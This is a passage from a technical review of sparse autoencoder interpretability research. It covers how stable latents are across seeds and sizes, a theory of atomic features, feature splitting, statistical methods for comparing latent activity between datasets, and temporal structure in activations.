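|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found L1 autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 autoencoders fired extremely rarely and matched poorly, which lowered the average. Comparing designs within the same range of firing frequencies would help show whether the designs themselves differ in stability.

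As a further control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the latents were stable, but automated explanations of them could still score highly, which supports using stability as a check on explanations.

### The theory of atomic features

These results could mean that there is no fixed set of features to find, which is roughly how Paulo and Belrose read theirs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose instead that a fixed set exists and that each autoencoder has room for only part of it. They start from one postulate, that the model's vector for an input x is

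f(x) = A z(x)

The columns of A are M directions of length 1, which they call atomic. The entries of z(x) are the features' activations, which are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero. A must also satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some positive constant γ and every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The difference between two sets of K activations has at most 2K nonzero entries, so this condition ensures that different activations always give different vectors.

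Their first theorem is that this description is unique among efficient ones, provided the inputs are varied enough to cover every combination of K features. Any other dictionary that reproduces f exactly and satisfies the same kind of condition must use at least K features on some input, or at least 2K if it is smaller than A. If it has the same M and K, it is A with its columns in a different order.

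Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. The new word makes descriptions of the pair shorter, but describing a tree alone then takes two words, the new one and another for "no sidewalk".

The proof shows that each atomic direction must be a combination of a few directions in the competing dictionary. If the competing dictionary never needs 2K directions at once, each atomic direction can be paired with one of the directions in its combination, without pairing any competing direction twice. The competing dictionary then needs at least M directions.

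Real autoencoders are smaller than A and only approximate. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers these cases. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of the probabilities for all features after the m most frequent. If an autoencoder with m latents has an error within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

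where C does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the autoencoder recovers more features, starting with the most frequent. Recovery here means both a high cosine similarity with the true direction and a high F1 for the firings.

This guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as the square of the rank, the number of features it covers grows only as the square root of m, so it covers fewer than six times as many features for an autoencoder 32 times as large. In SynthSAEBench, where frequencies fall much more slowly, features outside the 4,096 most frequent contribute about 9 to L0, and the most frequent feature has p = 0.4, so even with C = 1 the theorem would guarantee nothing for an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. Peng and colleagues recovered far more features in their simulations than the theorem guarantees, and they expect a stronger version is possible.

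### Whether prevalence includes strength

Peng and colleagues say that larger autoencoders recover the most prevalent features first. The theorem defines prevalence as firing frequency alone. It limits activation strength by assuming that all activations lie between 0 and 1 and that their probability density stays between two positive constants. This prevents one feature from being vastly stronger than another when active, so ranking features by frequency gives roughly the same order as ranking by energy.

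Without that assumption, the order could change. Unit A from the first section fires a hundred times less often than unit B but has about a hundred times its energy. An autoencoder with room for only one of them would reduce its error more by representing A. A theorem for features with unequal strengths would probably have to rank them by p(μ² + σ²).

In the experiments, activation strength does affect prevalence. Peng and colleagues pool all the positive activations in an autoencoder, take their median, and define a latent's prevalence as the share of inputs on which it exceeds that median. A latent that fires on 1% of inputs but always below the median therefore has a prevalence of zero, while one that fires on only 0.1% but always above the median has a prevalence of 0.1%. The finding that prevalent latents are easier to match could thus partly reflect activation strength. Reporting the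 results separately for p and μ would show how much of the effect is due to strength.

### Tests on autoencoders of different sizes and data

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. For most of the matching, they compared decoder directions, required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and chose the one-to-one pairing that gave the most matches.

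The theory predicts that many latents in a small autoencoder have matches in every larger one. In autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had such matches. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by activation correlation instead, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

The activation results are better evidence that larger autoencoders do more than divide features into ever narrower ones. If a latent splits into several parts, its correlation with one of them can reach 0.7 only if that part has at least about half of the original energy, so a latent that splits into ten equal parts would have no match.

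For Gemini, a control with different seeds puts the first result in context:

| Latents | Matched in another seed of the same size | Matched in every larger size | Number matched in every larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 303 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 2,974 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 15,881 |

At 32,768 latents, changing the seed loses nearly as many matches as changing the autoencoder's size. This comparison is rough because larger autoencoders have more latents to match with, and this size was compared with only two larger ones. As autoencoders grow from 4,096 to 32,768 latents, the share of matched latents falls, but their number rises more than fivefold. A possible explanation is that larger autoencoders find more reproducible features, along with even more that depend on the seed.

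The theory also predicts that autoencoders trained on different data share the features common to both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of texts, including one drawn from sources built on Wikipedia and one that excluded those sources. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of mixtures. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% of directions matched, and typically about 1% did. Some of the mixtures overlap, which should raise the matches for both methods. Part of the mismatch between autoencoders must also come from their different seeds, because even with identical data, 87% of latents matched in autoencoders with 4,096 latents and 55% in those with 32,768.

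Latents with high prevalence in both sets of texts were more likely to match. Prevalence distinguished matched from unmatched latents with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93. This fits the recovery principle, but also the simpler explanation that latents with more training examples are learned more reliably.

### Parent features that disappear and return

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger autoencoder replace a broad latent from a smaller one. A related problem is absorption, in which the broad latent survives but stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent fires. Both seem to conflict with the idea of a fixed set of features, because the broad feature appears to vanish as the autoencoder grows.

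Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a parent feature, such as "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat". An autoencoder with only one latent for these features learns mostly the parent direction, and the latent fires on all pets. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", mixed directions that they call molecules, so no latent fires on every pet. With three, the autoencoder can represent the parent and both children separately, so the parent latent reappears.

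They found this pattern among latents for words that start with "a". For each size, they chose the latent that best detected such words and measured the share it fired on within several groups:

| Latents | Words with "ab" | Words with "ap" | Words with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the autoencoder with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words. The two largest autoencoders had the highest average F1 for detecting both broad and narrow categories across word prefixes, places and biological species.

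However, the number of active latents per text also rose with size, from 32 in the smaller autoencoders to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues used 128 at every size, the dip for "a" disappeared. A low L0 favours mixed directions because representing "pet plus dog" as one direction uses one active latent, while representing "pet" and "dog" separately uses two. The disappearance of parents may therefore be mainly another consequence of too low an L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in their simulations. But using 128 at every size also lowered the share of 4,096-latent features that matched in every larger autoencoder, from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

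Matching by direction can also fail for parent and child features. If "dog" never fires without "pet", an autoencoder can subtract some of the pet direction from the dog latent and compensate by making the pet latent fire more strongly on dogs. The reconstruction and the firing events stay the same. If the two original directions are perpendicular and the autoencoder subtracts twice the pet direction, the dog latent's cosine similarity with the true dog direction falls to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A similarity threshold of 0.7 would then reject the dog latent, even though it fires on exactly the right inputs.

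Suvorikova and colleagues propose a way to match latents that split. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of its autoencoder's energy, then move this weight to the latents of another autoencoder in the way that minimizes total weighted dissimilarity, plus a small penalty that keeps the solution smooth. Suppose a latent splits into two with 64% and 36% of its energy. Their activation similarities to the original are 0.8 and 0.6, so a one-to-one rule with a threshold of 0.7 would record one match and one new latent. If these were the only latents, the proposed method would move 64% of the original's weight to one part and 36% to the other. In a full autoencoder, weight can also move to and from other latents, so the shares are harder to interpret.

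### How far the two sets of results conflict

The results of the seed experiments and the tests of the atomic theory are closer than their conclusions. At 32,768 latents, Paulo and Belrose found 42% of latents shared between seeds, and Peng and colleagues found 54.5% with a looser rule that ignores encoder directions. Both found that the share of latents that depend on the seed increases with autoencoder size. The figure of about 70% comes from autoencoders with 4,096 latents, where agreement between seeds is also high.

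The models also differ, since Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts, while the seed experiments used activations for single tokens inside language models. Vectors for whole texts may have fewer distinct features for punctuation marks and word fragments, which made up many of the unstable latents in GPT-2. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

The planes in GPT-2 could be a more basic problem for the theory. Three directions 120° apart in a plane add up to zero, which violates the condition on A for any K of 2 or more. If many real features lie in small subspaces, the uniqueness theorem does not apply to them, and even unlimited data and extra latents might not make their directions reproducible. Features outside such subspaces could still be atomic. The evidence best supports the view that a core of frequent features is reproducible. It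 is still unknown whether the rest are atoms that nobody has yet recovered reliably or have no unique description.

Peng and colleagues decompose the latents of smaller autoencoders into latents of their largest Gemini autoencoder, which they treat as stand-ins for atoms. They compared seeds only up to 32,768 latents, where agreement had already fallen to 54.5%. Training another autoencoder with 131,072 latents from a new seed would show how many of these stand-ins are reproducible, and whether the others are mostly rare, weak or confined to a shared subspace.

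## Comparing a feature's activity between two sets of texts

Comparing one latent's activity in two sets of texts requires no matching, because the latent has the same weights in both. It is harder to decide what "more active" means, because a latent can fire more often in one set and more strongly in the other.

### Splitting a difference in means

If subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two sets of texts, the difference in the latent's overall mean, pμ, splits exactly into two parts:

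p₂μ₂ − p₁μ₁ = (p₂ − p₁)(μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + (μ₂ − μ₁)(p₁ + p₂)/2

The frequency part is the change in frequency multiplied by the average of the two mean strengths. The strength part is the change in mean strength multiplied by the average frequency. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens with a mean strength of 5 in the first set, and on 2% with a mean strength of 4 in the second. Its overall mean rises from 0.05 to 0.08. The frequency part is 0.01 × 4.5 = +0.045, and the strength part is −1 × 0.015 = −0.015.

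An analyst could instead calculate each part by holding the other quantity at its value in the first set. The parts would then be +0.05 and −0.01, with another −0.01 left over because both quantities changed together. Using averages splits this remainder equally between the two parts, so swapping the sets only reverses the signs. If the latent never fires in one set, it has no mean strength there, and the whole difference comes from frequency.

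Splitting a change in mean activation into frequency and strength does not identify its cause. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 4 and exponentially distributed pre-activations with a mean of 1 fires on 1.8% of tokens, with a mean strength of 5. If every pre-activation is 10% higher in a second set of texts, the latent fires on 2.6% of tokens, with a mean strength of 5.1. About 95% of the rise in the overall mean is then attributed to frequency, even though the only change was that the pre-activations were slightly stronger.

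The mix of texts can also change a latent's frequency. Suppose a latent fires on 10% of tokens in source code and 0.1% in prose. If code makes up 10% of one collection and 20% of another, and the rest is prose, the latent's overall frequency almost doubles, from 1.1% to 2.1%, even though its frequency within each kind of text is the same.

### A question-mark latent that exposed a flaw in the data

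In the project that produced their frequency penalty, Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether latents could help detect harmful requests. They took harmful prompts from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that some of the Alpaca prompts were questions, while all the HarmBench prompts were instructions.

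A classifier trained on these prompts could have scored well by treating every question as harmless. The two collections also differed in other ways, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, so the team standardised the formatting before training its classifiers.

Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed the problem from a linear classifier alone, but they point out that another team found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most activated such a classifier. In this project, latents were more useful for noticing an unexpected difference than for the original task of detecting a known one. Classifiers that used a few latents generalised worse to new kinds of prompts than a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

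### Ranking latents by how much they differ

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares data sets by the share of documents in which a latent fires, defined as activating on more than one token. The method passes each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an autoencoder with 65,536 latents, ignores firing strength, and ranks latents by the difference in these shares. Llama only processes the documents, so the method also works on text that people or other models wrote.

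The ranking was validated on film descriptions with known genres and on answers that one model wrote in different tones. A judge model compared the top five latents with the known difference and gave 1 for the same property, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. An average of 0.75 could mean that half the latents matched exactly and the other half were related.

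Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other models. The latents suggested that Grok-4 was more likely to clarify ambiguous questions. A judge model that read the answers confirmed this, with a difference of 20 percentage points. This check is valuable because it measures the property in the text without relying on the latent's label.

However, document frequencies depend on document length. If a latent fires independently on 0.1% of tokens, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing at least one firing, and a 500-token answer has about a 39% chance. A model that writes longer answers would therefore seem to show almost every property more often. A judge would not correct for this, since a longer answer is more likely to contain the property somewhere. Comparing answers of similar length would reduce this effect.

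Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, keep the activation strengths when they select latents. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains a small autoencoder on vectors that represent whole texts. It then fits a Lasso regression to predict an outcome, such as a speaker's political party, from the latent activations. The regression's L1 penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and the method adjusts this penalty until a chosen number of latents remains, usually 20. A language model describes each of these latents, and another marks which new texts fit each description.

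A description is useful only if it predicts the outcome as well as the latent does. Movva and colleagues measure prediction by a separation score, the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that the scores of a latent and its description differ by at most

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the property, share where the latent is silent)

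If precision and recall are both 0.9 and both shares are 95%, δ is about 0.105. Most of the significant hypotheses in the study of news headlines had separation scores of 0.09 to 0.16, so this guarantee is weak unless a description is nearly perfect.

Their tests on new texts are better evidence. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24 for the best alternative method. On Wikipedia articles and congressional bills with known topics, the average F1 between the hypotheses and the true topics ranged from 0.47 to 0.67. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to account for known properties of the texts, which could prevent errors like the one in the source-code example.

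For images, *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares each latent's whole distribution of activations in two data sets using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The sign of the difference in means then determines which data set the latent belongs to. The divergence can detect differences that don't affect the mean. If a latent fires on 2% of images at strength 5 in one set and on 1% at strength 10 in the other, the distributions differ, but both means are 0.1, so the difference in means has no sign.

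Estimating the divergence requires a histogram. Flora and colleagues choose its bin width with the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which makes the width proportional to the range of the middle half of the values. That range is zero for any latent that fires on fewer than a quarter of images, so these latents need a fallback, such as a separate bin for zero.

The validation tests used sets of photographs with planted differences. For example, both sets contained dogs, but dogs appeared with surfboards only in one set and with motorcycles only in the other. The planted objects appeared in roughly 5% to 50% of the images. The best label among the top five latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the name of the planted object, compared with 0.30 for a method based on image captions. Planting a difference provides a known answer, but scoring against it may penalise other correct answers. In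 one test, the planted difference was horses and the method returned "pasture".

### Testing thousands of latents at once

The latents at the top of such a ranking will look interesting even when the two data sets do not differ. If an analyst tests 131,072 latents at the 5% level and none truly differs, about 6,550 will still appear significant. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example with 10,000 latents, of which 100 really differ. Even if the tests detect all 100, they also flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of the 595 discoveries are false.

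The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 131,072 latents, the cutoff is 0.05/131,072, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. A difference must then be about 5.1 standard errors from zero to be significant, up from 1.96. Detecting a given difference would therefore require roughly 6.7 times as many documents.

Rare latents may be unable to reach the corrected significance threshold. With two equally large sets, a latent that fires in only 22 documents cannot reach it even if all 22 are in the same set, because the probability of a split that extreme by chance is 2 × 0.5²² ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. An analyst can exclude these latents before checking which set they fire in, and then divide the significance level by a smaller number of tests.

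Another solution is to select latents using some of the texts and test them on the rest. Movva and colleagues test only 20 hypotheses on each set of new texts, so their corrected cutoff is 0.0025, or about three standard errors. But the selection step may discard a real difference.

Carlson tests every latent but tolerates a few errors, controlling the probability of k or more false discoveries. Like Jiang and colleagues, he records only whether a latent fires in a document, because he considers the meaning of firing strength poorly understood. To find the cutoff, he uses a bootstrap, a method that estimates random variation by repeatedly perturbing or resampling the data. Each repetition works as follows:

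1. Subtract each latent's average from its contribution to the test statistic in every document.
2. Multiply all of a document's values by the same random number from a standard normal distribution.
3. Add up the results for each latent and record the k-th largest total in absolute value.

The cutoff is the 95th percentile of the recorded totals. Because all latents in a document share one random number, the procedure preserves the correlations between latents that tend to fire together. If k is 10 and the test selects 100 latents, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most nine are false positives.

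The theory behind this procedure requires k to be small. Carlson suggests checking the choice of k by assigning documents to groups at random, since any difference found between random groups must be a false discovery.

### Documents as the unit of resampling

These corrections do not help if the standard errors are wrong. The sampling errors given earlier for rare latents assumed independent tokens, but a latent for legal language may fire hundreds of times in a contract and never in the next ten documents. If every document has m tokens, the effective number of independent tokens in a sample of n is approximately

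n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two tokens of the same document in whether the latent fires. A sample of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each contains a million tokens. If ρ is only 0.05, the denominator is about 51, and the sample is worth about 19,600 independent tokens.

Suppose the latent fires on 1.0% of tokens in one such sample and 1.1% in another. If we treat the tokens as independent, the difference is about 7 standard errors, which passes the Bonferroni cutoff for 131,072 tests. With the effective sample size, the difference is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

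Resampling whole documents avoids estimating ρ. An analyst draws documents at random with replacement from each set, recalculates the frequency and strength parts of the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval for each part. If two models have answered the same prompts, the analyst should resample prompts and keep each pair of answers together, because some prompts make a latent fire in both answers. Carlson's procedure also treats each document as one observation, so dependence between tokens in the same document does not invalidate the test.

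### What a standard autoencoder assumes about neighbouring tokens

Training an autoencoder involves an independence assumption too. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive it by treating training, as Girrbach and Akata do, as a search for the most probable latent activations. The sparsity penalty then expresses a prior, or how likely the activations were before seeing the data. The total penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

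P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λR(f₁)) × … × exp(−λR(f_T))

Here f_t is the set of latent activations on token t, and R is the penalty. The tokens are independent because each has its own factor in the product, and since these factors have the same form, the expected number of active latents is the same at every position. Shuffling the tokens would not change the loss. Latents can still fire in runs, because the model's activations may be similar from one token to the next, but the loss does not encourage this.

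Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of two language models violate both assumptions. The activations occupied steadily more dimensions later in the text, so later tokens may need more active latents. The correlation between activations at different positions also depended on where in the text they were. Up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. Any 500 vectors would explain some of the variance, so 80% overstates the role of context, but the correlations would be unlikely if the activations were independent.

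They also prove that if an autoencoder allows too few active latents for the number of directions in which activations vary locally, even nearby activations must use different sets of latents. A signal that changes smoothly through a passage could therefore appear as a series of short firings by several latents, and how often each latent fires would depend partly on the chosen L0.

Temporal Feature Analysis divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer estimates the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes what remains. Only the novel part has a sparsity constraint, so the method assumes independence for that part but not for the whole activation.

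Lubana and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK autoencoder. This is a weaker result than it seems, because the predictable part can use any number of latents. They then separated the slow and fast changes in the model's activations and measured how similar each was to the different codes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

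| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard autoencoders retain some slowly changing information but mix it with fast-changing information. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. The standard autoencoders' codes showed little similarity in either case. The predictable part was the only code that cleanly separated the user's text from the assistant's in conversations.

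The method was also tested on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping words by the predictable part gave the correct reading, while standard autoencoders gave the misleading one. Across 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, the similarities between phrases were stable for the predictable part but changed sharply for the others. However, stable similarities do not prove that the code contains a correct parse.

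Intervention gave more mixed results. The model was given random walks through a network of words and learned which words were neighbours. Replacing the predictable part of one word's code with that of another changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words, while replacing any other type of code did not work for any of them. In a deeper layer of a Llama model, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction, so standard autoencoders may suit late layers better than middle ones.

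### Latents that fire in long runs

A firing frequency does not show whether a latent's firings are scattered or consecutive. A latent for semicolons and a latent for legal language could each fire on 1% of tokens, but the first fires on single tokens throughout a collection while the second stays active for whole passages. If all of a latent's runs have the same length and occur independently, a million tokens give:

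| Length of each run | Number of runs at p = 1% | Relative error of the estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 tokens | 1,000 | 3% |
| 100 tokens | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 32% |

The frequency p also equals rL, where r is the number of runs that start per token and L is their mean length, so the overall mean is rLμ. Suppose that, per million tokens, the legal latent fires in 100 runs of 100 tokens in one collection and 100 runs of 200 tokens in another. Its frequency is 1% in the first and 2% in the second, although legal passages are equally common in both. If each passage is in a separate document and the collections have the same number of documents, the share of documents in which the latent fires is also the same.
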